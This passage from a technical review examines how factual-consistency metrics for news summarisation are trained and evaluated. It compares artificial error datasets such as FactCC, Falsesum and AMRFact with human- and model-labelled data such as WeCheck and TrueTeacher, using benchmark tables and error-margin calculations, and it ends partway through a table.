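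Their other experiments don't have this problem. Adding the empty phrase "the document discusses" to a summary raised the scores of several metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. MiniCheck often lowered its score when a rewrite introduced a negation without changing the meaning. Empty phrases also easily inflated the scores of SummaC-Conv, which is mostly an entailment model trained on human-written pairs, so artificial errors can't be the only cause. The phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) extended this approach to long sources, testing six metrics on seven kinds of harmless rewriting. It found the metrics less reliable on information-dense claims that overlap in meaning with large parts of the source.

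### Edits that leave the facts unchanged

Artificial data can also contain wrong labels, because the altered text is sometimes still correct. Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the summaries that Falsesum labels inconsistent. The label was right for 86% of those generated with the intrinsic code and 81% of those generated with the extrinsic code. In the others, the generator had sometimes guessed the hidden phrase correctly or chosen one with a similar meaning. A metric trained on these examples learns to reject some harmless rewording, which is a particular problem for abstractive summaries.

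Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a randomly chosen CNN article about a Los Angeles firetruck that sank into a "water-logged sinkhole" on a Tuesday morning. They looked at one supposedly inconsistent summary from each dataset:

- **FactEdit** replaced "to flooding call" with "rescue", giving "Firefighters in truck were responding rescue when incident happened". This damages the grammar but doesn't state anything false.
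- **DocNLI** changed "Tuesday morning" to "Tuesday night", which is a real error. Its three other edits changed no facts. One of them turned the "flooding call" into an "emergency call".
- **FactCC** turned the "firetruck" into a "fire engine" and duplicated several words. Gekhman and colleagues count "fire engine" as a factual error, but most readers would consider the two words synonyms.
- **Falsesum** wrote that the truck was "nearly swallowed by water", which the article supports well enough.
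- **TrueTeacher**, using a real summarisation model, had "A firefighter has rescued a truck that sank in Los Angeles, causing extensive flooding." The article describes a rescue by several crews, and the flooding came before the truck sank.

A single article can't show how often this happens, and the comparison comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who developed one of the five datasets. They averaged Falsesum's two percentages to estimate that 83.5% of all its labels are right, and also used that figure in an experiment on label quality. But Utama and colleagues had checked only the altered summaries, which make up half the dataset. If the unaltered references in the other half are all consistent, about 92% of Falsesum's labels are right, slightly more than the 89% that Gekhman and colleagues found in 100 of their own examples.

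Training on TrueTeacher's wrong labels would make a metric too lenient, whereas training on Falsesum's would make it too strict. In TrueTeacher, ten of the 50 summaries labelled consistent contained errors, while only one of the 50 labelled inconsistent was in fact consistent.

Heavier editing makes the labels more likely to be correct. Yin and colleagues checked 200 of DocNLI's altered summaries and found none that was still true, which they attributed to the large number of replacements. DocNLI's labels are therefore more accurate than Falsesum's, but they are also easier to guess from surface clues. Proebsting and Poliak found the same pattern among their language models. The two researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 84% of Mistral's, and the hypothesis-only classifiers scored 96% and 86%. Part of this is automatic, since a classifier can't reliably guess a label that is wrong.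 But accurate labels don't have to be easy to guess, since the researchers agreed with 93% of the labels in the human-written data, where the classifier scored only 72%.

### Tests of errors written by language models

Recent training sets often contain errors that a large language model wrote on request, and researchers have begun to run similar tests on them. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote the faulty texts. They trained a classifier with the sources and then tested it without them. For summaries, the F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.73. For answers to questions, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the classifier barely needed the source to judge them.

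The F1 of 0.73 for summaries suggests few surface clues, since half of HaluEval's examples are faulty and calling every example faulty would already give 0.67. However, this version of the test probably understates the clues, because the classifier was trained with the sources present. A classifier trained on the summaries alone, as in Utama and colleagues' test, might find more.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared the wording of faulty and correct answers in six datasets. A simple measure of word similarity reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval's question-answering data, but about 0.50 on two datasets of answers that models had generated freely. The measure uses the correct answer, which a metric would not have in practice, so the result shows that the constructed errors are worded distinctively, but not that any particular metric exploits this.

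*HalluPeer* (2026) reports more encouraging results for scientific peer reviews. Its detectors were trained on errors inserted by the language model Qwen3-32B and did almost as well on errors inserted by two other models, so they are unlikely to have learned patterns peculiar to Qwen. They could still rely on patterns that language models share. Proebsting and Poliak's results suggest that such patterns are common, since their classifier trained on Llama's examples scored 81% on GPT-4's examples but 58% on human-written ones.

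*HalluPeer* therefore also searched 1,161 real reviews by hand and found 20 genuine errors. A detector trained only on artificial errors caught all 20, which is strong evidence that it had learned more than the quirks of generated text. However, its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector wrongly flagged about 250 of them, and fewer than one flag in ten was correct.

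## Tests on real summaries of metrics trained on artificial errors

The best early evidence for training on artificial errors comes from FactCC. In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues trained the language model BERT on their million altered sentences and tested it on 503 real summary sentences that they had labelled by hand. Its balanced accuracy was 74.2%. They also trained BERT on MNLI, a large entailment dataset written by people, and on FEVER, a dataset for fact checking. Those versions scored 51.5% and 52.1%, barely better than guessing.

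### What FactCC caught

The paper also gives FactCC an F1 of 0.51. About 62 of the 503 sentences are inconsistent. If the number is exactly 62, both scores are possible only if FactCC flagged 36 of those sentences and 43 of the 441 consistent ones. That means it caught 58% of the errors, and more than half of its flags were false alarms. The versions trained on MNLI and FEVER caught only a few errors. The researchers looked through FactCC's mistakes and found mostly common-sense errors, which none of their rules produce.

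Laban and colleagues blamed the entailment models' poor results on the length of the input. A premise in MNLI averages 22 words, while the articles in FactCC's test data average 546. The simplest version of their own method, which compares single sentences and uses no artificial errors, scored 83.8% on the same 503 sentences. It also used a different entailment model and a threshold tuned on human labels, so input length may not explain the whole improvement.

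Utama and colleagues tested almost the same model with different training data and inputs. RoBERTa trained on MNLI scored 57.4% on FactCC's labelled sentences when it received the whole article, and 72.1% when it compared single sentences. Adding 100,000 FactCC examples to its training data raised its whole-article score to 73.9%. Most of the advantage from the FactCC examples thus disappears when the MNLI model gets short inputs like those it was trained on. However, comparing single sentences takes much more computing because the model has to run once for every pair of sentences.

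A second test in FactCC's paper supports the same conclusion. Each item pairs one article sentence with a correct and an incorrect claim, and the model should score the correct claim higher. On these short inputs, FactCC got 30.0% of the pairs wrong, only 2.4 points fewer than the best entailment model, at 32.4%. BERT trained on entailment data got 35.9% wrong.

### The margin of error on 503 sentences

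Later researchers reused the same 503 sentences to compare metrics, often over differences of a few points. Balanced accuracy gives the 62 inconsistent sentences as much weight as the 441 consistent ones, so chance plays a large part. If a metric judges a share r of n₁ inconsistent sentences correctly and a share s of n₂ consistent ones, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

½ √( r(1 − r)/n₁ + s(1 − s)/n₂ )

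For FactCC, the standard error of balanced accuracy is ½ √(0.58 × 0.42/62 + 0.90 × 0.10/441), or 0.032. The 95% margin is about twice that, or roughly 6 points either way, so the true balanced accuracy could plausibly lie between 68% and 80%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 62 inconsistent sentences. Halving the margin would require a test set about four times as large, or some 2,000 labelled sentences.

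Each additional error a metric detects raises its balanced accuracy by 0.8 points. If metric A detects five errors that metric B misses, B detects two that A misses, and they do equally well on consistent sentences, A scores 2.4 points higher. A split of five to two could easily be due to chance, but FactCC's lead of more than 20 points over BERT trained on MNLI is far too large for chance to explain.

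The margin doesn't cover wrong labels or differences between training runs. It also leaves out the effect of using human-labelled data to choose the best version of a model, as Kryściński and colleagues did with a separate set of 931 sentences.

### From over 90% on artificial errors to guessing on XSum

In 2021, Goyal and Durrett tested the same models on artificial and real errors. For both CNN/DM and XSum, they made one training set with FactCC's rules and another from low-ranked paraphrases. They trained three models on each set, all based on the language model Electra: a classifier that labels the summary as a whole, the grammar-based metric DAE, and a version of DAE trained only on summary-level labels. The real errors came from FactCC's 503 sentences and 500 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled.

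| Training errors | Model | CNN/DM, artificial | CNN/DM, real | XSum, artificial | XSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | Classifier | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| FactCC's rules | DAE | 95.4% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| FactCC's rules | DAE, summary labels | 94.8% | 75.2% | 95.3% | 53.6% |
| Paraphrases | Classifier | 91.2% | 64.4% | 97.9% | 54.2% |
| Paraphrases | DAE | 97.3% | 72.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% |
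| Paraphrases | DAE, summary labels | 97.8% | 71.1% | 95.9% | 51.6% |

The artificial test examples were new to the models, but Goyal and Durrett had made them in the same way as the training examples. The models scored 19 to 27 points lower on real summaries from CNN/DM and 42 to 45 points lower on those from XSum. These drops are far larger than sampling error can explain. About 10% of the labelled XSum summaries are consistent. If the 500 test summaries have the same mix, the margin of error on XSum is about 7 points, and all six XSum results are compatible with guessing.

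High scores on artificial errors also didn't predict which metric would work best on real summaries. The version of DAE that scored highest on artificial CNN/DM errors, at 97.8%, came second to last on real summaries. All three models did somewhat better on real CNN/DM summaries after training on errors made with FactCC's rules than after training on the more natural paraphrase errors.

Goyal and Durrett also tracked accuracy on CNN/DM during training. Accuracy on artificial errors rose steadily, while accuracy on human-labelled summaries went up and down, especially with FactCC's rules. They used human-labelled data to decide which version of each model to keep. A developer with only artificial errors couldn't do this and might keep a worse version, so the CNN/DM results may be somewhat optimistic.

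### Unrealistic errors or wrong labels

Goyal and Durrett attribute the XSum results to a fundamental difference between artificial and real errors. Their error counts support this, since in most of its errors on XSum, BART added material from outside the article. Swapping names within an article cannot imitate such errors.

Wrong labels could have the same effect, because the paraphrase data treat all of XSum's reference summaries as consistent, including the roughly three quarters with unsupported content. High scores on artificial test examples don't reveal this problem because those examples contain the same wrong labels. How much the problem affects the rule-based data is less clear, because the paper describes applying the rules to reference summaries but shows an altered article sentence in one of its illustrations.

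Metrics trained on CNN/DM and tested on XSum help to separate the two explanations, because XSum's faulty references aren't used to train them. Lee and colleagues trained Electra on several datasets and averaged its balanced accuracy over three sets of labelled XSum summaries. It scored 61.2% when trained on FactCC's data and 60.9% with MFMA's. Wrong labels in XSum therefore can't be the only cause of poor results there. Training on FEVER, which contains no summaries, also gave 60.9%, so the artificial errors had no clear advantage over ordinary fact-checking data on XSum.

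These scores are still higher than the 51% to 54% that Goyal and Durrett found, so the wrong labels may have lowered those earlier scores by several points. But the test summaries differed, and the gap is not much larger than the margin of error. Metrics trained on CNN/DM are also at a disadvantage because their consistent examples contain little of the heavy rewording found in XSum.

A metric trained on FactCC's artificial errors can do better than guessing on XSum. Luo and colleagues used them to train DeBERTa, a much larger model that had already learned entailment from MNLI, and it reached 66.0% on the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues. How much of that score came from the artificial errors is unknown. Unrealistic errors and unfamiliar wording together probably explain more of the failure on XSum than wrong labels do, but no experiment here separates their effects. A direct test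 would train two copies of a model on XSum, one of them without the faulty references. Goyal and Durrett got much better results by training on human-labelled XSum summaries, but those data have both real errors and correct labels, so the improvement could come from either or both.

### FactCC and MFMA on six test sets

FactCC's 503 sentences come from ten summarisation models for CNN/DM, and its developers wrote their rules after studying the output of such models. Laban and colleagues assembled a broader benchmark. The table shows balanced accuracy reported by Luo and colleagues, who ran MFMA themselves and took the other scores from Laban and colleagues. The last two columns show entailment models that use no artificial errors.

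| Test set | Summaries | Consistent | FactCC | MFMA | Entailment, whole source | Entailment, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 400 | 78.0% | 63.1% | 64.6% | 57.6% | 70.4% |
| FactCC | 503 | 87.7% | 75.9% | 84.5% | 61.3% | 83.8% |
| FRANK | 1,575 | 33.6% | 59.4% | 81.3% | 63.6% | 79.0% |
| SummEval | 850 | 90.6% | 60.1% | 75.5% | 66.6% | 78.7% |
| Polytope | 634 | 6.5% | 61.0% | 58.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
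| XSumFaith | 1,250 | 10.4% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 57.5% | 58.4% |
| Average | | | 62.9% | 69.6% | 61.3% | 72.1% |

FactCC did much better on its own test set than on any of the other five, where it averaged 60.2%. An entailment model that received the whole source averaged slightly more on those five, at 61.3%. FactCC's advantage over entailment models, which Kryściński and colleagues found in 2019, had disappeared on these test sets, although the entailment model in this comparison was newer than BERT.

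MFMA did better overall, but its scores also varied widely across test sets. It scored highest on FactCC's test set, and Lee and colleagues had used the matching development set to decide how much text to hide. Its score on XSumFaith was close to chance.

Polytope is an odd test of factual consistency because it counts omission as an accuracy error, so a summary can count as inconsistent for leaving something out. A metric that checks whether the source supports each statement cannot detect omissions, which may be one reason all four methods scored about 60%.

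MFMA's balanced accuracy of 81.3% on FRANK is hard to interpret because FRANK mixes two datasets. In its test set, 56.3% of the CNN/DM summaries are consistent, but only 5.1% of the XSum summaries are. A program that accepted every CNN/DM summary and rejected every XSum summary, without checking any facts, would be right about 93% of the consistent summaries and 63% of the inconsistent ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 78%, only slightly below MFMA's. When Lee and colleagues tested MFMA separately on FRANK's two parts, with a stricter rule for calling a summary consistent, it scored 69.2% on CNN/DM and 59.6% on XSum.

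### Correlation with human judgement

Pagnoni and colleagues, who built FRANK, had recognised this problem and used partial correlations, which compare a metric's scores with human judgements after removing the differences between datasets and between summarisation models. FactCC's partial correlation was 0.20 overall, 0.36 on CNN/DM and 0.07 on XSum. Even on CNN/DM, FactCC's scores account for only about 13% of the variation in human judgements.

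FactCC's rank correlations were 0.30, 0.33 and 0.25, so on XSum its ordering of summaries was more informative than its raw scores. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the reference summary, had an overall partial correlation of 0.14. BERTScore scored 0.27 on the first measure, higher than FactCC, although its developers hadn't designed it to detect factual errors.

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, compared metrics on artificial and real errors more directly. They tested ten metrics, not including FactCC, so their study used artificial errors to test metrics, not to train them. They took 500 reference summaries from each of three datasets: CNN/DM, XSum and SAMSum, a collection of written dialogues. They tried to insert one, two or three errors into each summary and checked whether the average score fell as the number of errors rose. For real errors, they labelled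 250 summaries that the language model T5 had written for each of XSum and SAMSum.

A useful metric has a negative correlation with the number of errors. The table shows five of the ten metrics, with simulated errors in names and other entities:

| Metric | XSum, simulated | XSum, real | SAMSum, simulated | SAMSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | −1.00 | −0.17 | −1.00 | 0.03 |
| SummaQA (F1) | −0.99 | −0.12 | −1.00 | −0.14 |
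| ROUGE-3 | −0.87 | −0.12 | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| FEQA | −1.00 | 0.04 | −1.00 | −0.03 |
| BLANC-Help | −0.99 | 0.04 | −1.00 | −0.01 |

The sizes of the simulated and real correlations are not comparable. Each simulated correlation is calculated from only three points, the average scores at the three error levels. Averaging over hundreds of summaries removes most of the noise, so a correlation of −1.00 shows only that the average fell steadily. BERTScore's average on XSum, for instance, fell from 83.53 to 83.21. The real correlations are calculated from individual summaries, mostly labelled by one person, and noisy labels weaken any correlation.

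ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L gave higher scores to XSum summaries with more simulated errors of some kinds, such as added negations, and they also failed on real XSum summaries. FEQA, which generates questions about the summary and answers them from the source, did very well on simulated errors, but its scores were unrelated to real ones. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that simulated errors are useful for finding weak metrics, but that metrics must still be tested on human-labelled summaries.

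### Whether better artificial errors help

Utama and colleagues tested whether Falsesum's more natural errors make better training data than FactCC's. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI plus 100,000 examples from one of several datasets, and averaged five training runs for each:

| Added examples | FactCC | Ranksum | QAGS | SummEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocNLI | 58.1% | 53.6% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 55.4% |
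| FactCC | 73.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Falsesum | 83.5% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% | 74.2% |

(Ranksum measures how often a metric ranks a consistent summary first. The other columns show balanced accuracy. FactCC's four scores actually average 68.7%, slightly below the figure in the paper.)

Training on Falsesum gave better results than training on FactCC's data on all four test sets. The largest gain, almost 10 points, was on FactCC's own labelled sentences. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that gain, because Utama and colleagues combined the development and test sets, which gave them roughly 200 inconsistent sentences and a margin of error of about 3 points. Leaving out Falsesum's intrinsic errors lowered the average to 69.1%, about the same as with FactCC's data, while leaving out the extrinsic errors lowered it only to 72.0%. This fits the finding that summarisers trained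 on CNN/DM mostly make intrinsic errors.

The ranking of training sets can change with how researchers use them. Training on DocNLI's examples gave 58.1% on FactCC's labelled sentences in this experiment. Lee and colleagues, who used Electra and the full DocNLI training set, got 71.0% on the test portion of those sentences. In their study, MFMA's data averaged 73.9% on four CNN/DM test sets, against 68.2% for FactCC's data. Without the FactCC test set, MFMA's lead shrinks from 5.7 to 3.1 points.

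Falsesum lost its advantage over FactCC in a later comparison. Qiu and colleagues, who developed AMRFact, retrained a larger version of RoBERTa separately on the full FactCC and Falsesum datasets, then tested it on AggreFact's summaries from its most advanced models. The model averaged 57.4% over CNN/DM and XSum when trained on FactCC's data, but only 52.6% when trained on Falsesum's. Different test summaries may partly explain the reversal. Utama and colleagues had also mixed Falsesum with almost 400,000 MNLI examples, which may have limited the harm from its wrong labels.

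AMRFact scored 72.3% on CNN/DM and 64.1% on XSum. Its average of 68.2% was the highest in the comparison, just above the 67.9% of a method that prompts GPT-4 Turbo. That method and SummaC-Conv both did better than AMRFact on XSum. The paper gives AMRFact's CNN/DM score a 95% margin of error of 2.5 points, which seems too small. Even if half of the 559 test summaries were inconsistent and AMRFact judged both halves equally well, the margin would be 3.7 points.

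Much of AMRFact's advantage comes from its filter for unsuitable altered summaries. Qiu and colleagues also applied the filter to the older datasets:

| Training data | Average without filter | Average with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| FactCC | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| AMRFact | 61.1% | 68.2% |

Filtering kept only 8% of FactCC's million examples but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. The simple word swaps that remained were nearly as useful as AMRFact's edits to sentence meaning, trailing by 2.4 points. However, Qiu and colleagues chose the filter's thresholds using human-labelled summaries from the same benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to other data.

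AMRFact was also retrained without each type of error in turn. Removing discourse-link errors lowered the average the most, to 63.4%, although the data contained only about 290 of them. This may show how useful the missing error types are, but such a large effect from so few examples could also reflect variation between training runs.

Qiu and colleagues examined 50 summaries that AMRFact had accepted but human annotators had labelled inconsistent, and judged the human label wrong in 15 of them. In another eight, the summary added a fact that was true but absent from the article. AMRFact may have accepted these because RoBERTa had learned the facts in pretraining.

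The choice of language model can matter more than the choice of artificial errors. Luo and colleagues trained a DeBERTa model on FactCC's data, and it averaged 74.4% over the six test sets, compared with 62.9% for the original FactCC. Model size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because DeBERTa had already been trained on MNLI and received only the most relevant parts of each source. Still, the 11.5-point improvement is more than twice what Utama and colleagues gained by replacing FactCC's errors with Falsesum's.

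## Experiments that train on real summaries instead of artificial errors

Developers can instead train factuality metrics on summaries that summarisation models wrote, but people or other models must then label those summaries. In 2021, Goyal and Durrett used human-labelled summaries to train the three factuality models that had done little better than guessing on XSum after training on artificial errors.

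### Two thousand labelled XSum summaries

Maynez and colleagues had labelled 2,500 XSum summaries. Goyal and Durrett kept 500 of them for testing and trained on the other 2,000, whereas their artificial training sets had 40,000 to 50,000 examples. The table shows balanced accuracy on the 500 test summaries:

| Model | Artificial errors, better of two sets | 2,000 human-labelled summaries |
|---|---|---|
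| Classifier | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| DAE, summary labels | 53.6% | 70.9% |
| DAE, word-level marks | 53.0% | 78.7% |

The margin of error is about 7 points, so chance could explain the increase from 65.6% to 70.9%, but it is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap between the classifier and the full version of DAE.

The full version did best because it had more labels to learn from. DAE judges every grammatical link between two words. The annotators had marked the unsupported words in each summary, and Goyal and Durrett counted a link as wrong if it included a marked word. In "Swimmers in a northern town are to lose their Victorian pool", an annotator would mark "northern" and "Victorian". DAE then learns that the links "northern town" and "Victorian pool" are wrong and that most of the others are right, while the classifier learns only that something in the sentence is wrong. A 20-word summary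 has nearly 20 links, so 2,000 summaries provide about 40,000 labels.

The middle version of DAE gets one label per summary and has to find the faulty link itself. For an inconsistent summary, training maximises

1 − P(link 1 is right) × P(link 2 is right) × …

over the links that don't also occur in the article. This value is high as soon as the model is confident that at least one link is wrong.

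The scores may be slightly too high. Maynez and colleagues labelled five summaries of each article, including the reference, so if the data was split by summary rather than by article, the models could have trained on other summaries of the test articles.

The larger problem was on CNN/DM, where the best of the three models scored only 55.9%. DAE had reached 76.7% there after training on errors made with FactCC's rules. Training on real errors from XSum therefore worked much worse on CNN/DM than training on artificial errors made from CNN/DM itself. This fits Goyal and Durrett's error counts, in which most XSum errors are added facts, while most CNN/DM errors come from shortening or merging sentences.

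### Adding human labels to FactCC

Training on both datasets should help with this. Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FactGraph*, pooled the human labels of four earlier projects, which gave them 8,667 training examples and 600 test examples from CNN/DM and XSum. They trained FactCC further on these labels and compared it with the original:

| | Both datasets | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
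| Balanced accuracy, FactCC | 76.0% | 69.0% | 55.9% |
| Balanced accuracy, with human labels | 83.9% | 68.0% | 58.3% |
| Plain accuracy, FactCC | 76.3% | 77.8% | 73.9% |
| Plain accuracy, with human labels | 84.2% | 83.7% | 84.9% |

(The paper calls the second measure micro F1, which equals plain accuracy when every summary gets one verdict.)

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute a large improvement to the human labels, especially on XSum. But within each dataset, balanced accuracy barely changed while plain accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points. That happens when a metric learns to predict the more common label more often, which is "consistent" for CNN/DM and "inconsistent" for XSum. As with FRANK, a metric gets a higher pooled score if it can tell the two datasets apart.

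When Ribeiro and colleagues tested FactCC on FRANK, they left FRANK's labels out of the training data and, like Pagnoni and colleagues, used partial correlations. Training on human labels raised FactCC's correlation with human judgements from 0.06 to 0.24 on XSum and from 0.36 to 0.40 on CNN/DM, but its rank correlation fell slightly on both.

FactGraph, the researchers' own metric, receives graphs of the meaning of the summary and of the most relevant source sentences in addition to the text. It learned more than FactCC from the same human labels, reaching a balanced accuracy of 76.0% on CNN/DM and 69.9% on XSum. These scores are from its best version, whose text component was first trained on artificial data. Without that step, it scored 74.1% and 70.4%. Results varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so the artificial data made no clear difference on either dataset.

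### FactFT and its eight consistent XSum summaries

Luo and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of human labels with artificial errors by training the same DeBERTa model on each. The artificial training data were FactCC's million altered sentences. The human-labelled data, used to train their metric FactFT, came from the development sets of the six datasets that Laban and colleagues had assembled. Luo and colleagues removed every summary whose article also appeared in a test set, which left 2,857. To keep the large model from memorising so few examples, they froze it and trained only added weights equal to 0.14% of the total.

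| Test set | Training summaries from the same dataset | FactFT, human labels | Same model, FactCC's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 1,281 | 82.3% | 78.0% |
| FactCC | 886 | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| FRANK | 444 | 87.1% | 78.2% |
| SummEval | 0 | 85.7% | 74.2% |
| Polytope | 201 | 51.0% | 60.9% |
| XSumFaith | 45 | 57.7% | 66.0% |
| Average | | 75.8% | 74.4% |

The averages differ by only 1.4 points because gains on four test sets were largely offset by losses on the other two. On the first four, training on human labels scored an average of 6.6 points higher than training on artificial errors, even though the artificial set was about 350 times larger. The biggest gain was on SummEval, which contributed no training examples, so what FactFT had learned carried over to other CNN/DM summaries. The gain on FRANK is harder to interpret because FRANK mixes CNN/DM with XSum. On Polytope and XSumFaith,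 training on human labels scored 8 to 10 points lower.

The training data explain much of the failure on XSumFaith. Only 129 of the 2,857 training summaries come from XSum, and only eight of those are consistent. A model trained on them can learn to reject almost any summary written in that style, and FactFT did wrongly reject many consistent ones. Luo and colleagues give the same explanation. For Polytope, they suspect the cause is its unusual labelling rules, which count omissions as errors.

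FactFT was still somewhat better at ranking these summaries than at classifying them as factual or not. Its ROC-AUC was 66.8% on Polytope and 64.7% on XSumFaith, so adjusting the threshold for each dataset would have recovered part of the lost performance. But choosing that threshold requires labelled summaries from the same dataset.

Luo and colleagues also trained on five of the six datasets and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The score on CoGenSumm fell from 82.3% to 77.4%, and those on FactCC, FRANK and SummEval fell by less than 2 points. The scores on Polytope and XSumFaith rose to 57.9% and 63.1%. The researchers think these two scores rose because this time they used labelled summaries from the left-out dataset to choose the best version of the model.

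FactFT missed a smaller share of every type of error than MFMA, the metric trained on refilled phrases. It missed 7.8% of wrong entities, for example, compared with 20.6% for MFMA. Artificial errors imitate wrong entities best, so training on real summaries may help even with the types of error that artificial data already reproduces. The comparison is rough, though, because the two metrics use different language models and FactFT rejects XSum summaries more readily.

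Detectors that read a language model's internal activations also have trouble with unfamiliar data. When *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested such detectors, none beat chance outside the kind of data it had trained on.

### WeCheck: a label from three metrics

Human labels are too expensive to collect for every new kind of summary. *WeCheck* replaces them with the combined opinion of existing metrics:

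1. BART models trained on CNN/DM and XSum write the summaries. The training data also include dialogue responses and paraphrases.
2. Three metrics score each text: QAFactEval, which compares answers to questions, SummaC, which compares single sentences, and a DeBERTa model trained on four entailment datasets.
3. Each metric's scores become votes. The highest scores count as "consistent" and the lowest as "inconsistent", and the metric abstains on any in between.
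4. A statistical model turns the votes into a probability that the text is consistent.
5. The same DeBERTa model trains on these probabilities, after a filter has removed the least certain ones.

In the fourth step, each metric i has a probability βᵢ of voting at all and a probability αᵢ of being right when it does. If the true label is y, the metric therefore votes correctly with probability βᵢαᵢ, votes wrongly with probability βᵢ(1 − αᵢ), and abstains with probability 1 − βᵢ. The model assumes that the metrics make their mistakes independently and that both labels are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

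P(consistent | votes) = C / (C + I)

where C is the product of the probabilities of all the votes if the text is consistent, and I is the same product if it is inconsistent.

Nobody tells the model how accurate each metric is. It estimates this from how often the metrics agree. If two metrics are independent and agree on a share a₁₂ of the texts, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1)

Three metrics give three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies. Suppose metrics 1 and 2 agree on 62% of texts, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 66%. The left-hand sides are 0.24, 0.48 and 0.32, so (2α₁ − 1)² = 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36, and α₁ is 0.8. The other two accuracies come out at 0.7 and 0.9. (WeCheck fits its model by a general statistical procedure, but this is the information it relies on.)

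Suppose metrics 1 and 2 label a summary consistent and metric 3 labels it inconsistent. Leaving out the βs, which cancel, C is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056 and I is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054. A majority vote would label the summary consistent, but WeCheck gives it only a 0.51 probability of being consistent.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because two of the three metrics are entailment models and the third, QAFactEval, uses an entailment model to compare answers. When the metrics make the same mistake, the statistical model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

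The voting settings given in the paper are also puzzling. The top 75% of scores count as "consistent" and the bottom 25% as "inconsistent", so no metric would ever abstain. The filter in the last step uses the same rule, so it would remove nothing. Yet removing the filter lowered the results, so the researchers probably used different settings for the filter.

The table compares WeCheck with FactCC and with its own three voters on the summaries in *TRUE*. The figures are ROC-AUC in percent.

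| Metric | FRANK | SummEval | QAGS, CNN/DM | QAGS, XSum | Maynez and colleagues, XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 76.4 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 64.9 | 59.4 | 70.6 |
| QAFactEval | 87.8 | 77.4 | 83.3 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 78.8 |
| SummaC | 88.9 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 71.1 | 80.1 |
| DeBERTa, entailment only | 85.7 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 77.2 |
| WeCheck | 88.1 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

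On FRANK, SummEval and the CNN/DM part of QAGS, at least one voter was slightly better than WeCheck. WeCheck's lead comes from the two XSum sets, above all the summaries of Maynez and colleagues, where it beat its best voter by 9.5 points. When the researchers sorted all the texts in *TRUE* by their number of new words, the older metrics got worse as rewording increased, while WeCheck stayed at about 85%. Metrics trained on artificial errors had failed most clearly on heavily reworded text, but WeCheck's training data included thousands of reworded summaries with usable labels.

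*WeCheck* reports ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time. Skipping the entailment training was by far the most harmful change, lowering the average on summaries from 83.0% to 67.8%, so real summaries with machine labels were evidently not enough on their own. Replacing the statistical model with a plain average of the three scores gave 81.7%, and a majority vote gave 81.5%. The entailment model alone scored 77.2%, so averaging achieved more than three quarters of the full method's gain. Three more elaborate statistical models did worse than averaging.

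Removing the filter lowered performance on summaries by 1.4 points. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports a similar benefit from discarding cases where metrics disagree, though it uses the labels to train summarisers, not metrics.

### TrueTeacher: a label from one large model

By 2023, a single language model could outperform the combined metrics. Gekhman and colleagues used Google's FLAN-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, to label summaries to train a much smaller metric. To produce the summaries, they trained five sizes of the language model T5 on XSum, from T5-small to T5-11B (11 billion parameters), and had each one summarise articles from CNN/DM. FLAN-PaLM then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each summary could be inferred from its article. Giving it worked examples or asking it to reason step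 by step changed its accuracy by less than half a point.

This produced 1.4 million summaries, 34% of which FLAN-PaLM labelled inconsistent. The rate was 68% for the smallest summariser and 14% for the largest, and the two smallest models wrote about 65% of all the inconsistent examples. The errors are real, but many come from weak summarisers.

In the human check of 100 examples, 89 labels were right, and 10 of the 11 wrong labels were too lenient. The researchers first tried crowd workers for this check, but switched to colleagues with experience in the task because the crowd workers' ratings were so poor.

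A T5-11B model trained on these labels and on ANLI, a human-written entailment dataset, reached an average ROC-AUC of 87.8% on the summaries in *TRUE*. The same model trained on ANLI alone scored 82.7%, and WeCheck scored 83.0%. FLAN-PaLM, which produced the labels and is about 50 times larger than T5-11B, scored 84.9%.

### One hundred thousand examples from each method

The older methods had used smaller models and different amounts of data, so a score of 87.8% doesn't show that real summaries are better training data than artificial errors. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained the same T5-11B model on 100,000 examples from each method, half of them consistent and all based on CNN/DM articles. They tested the resulting metrics on summaries of CNN/DM and XSum articles. The table gives ROC-AUC in percent for training with and without ANLI.

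| Training data | CNN/DM tests, alone | CNN/DM tests, with ANLI | XSum tests, alone | XSum tests, with ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
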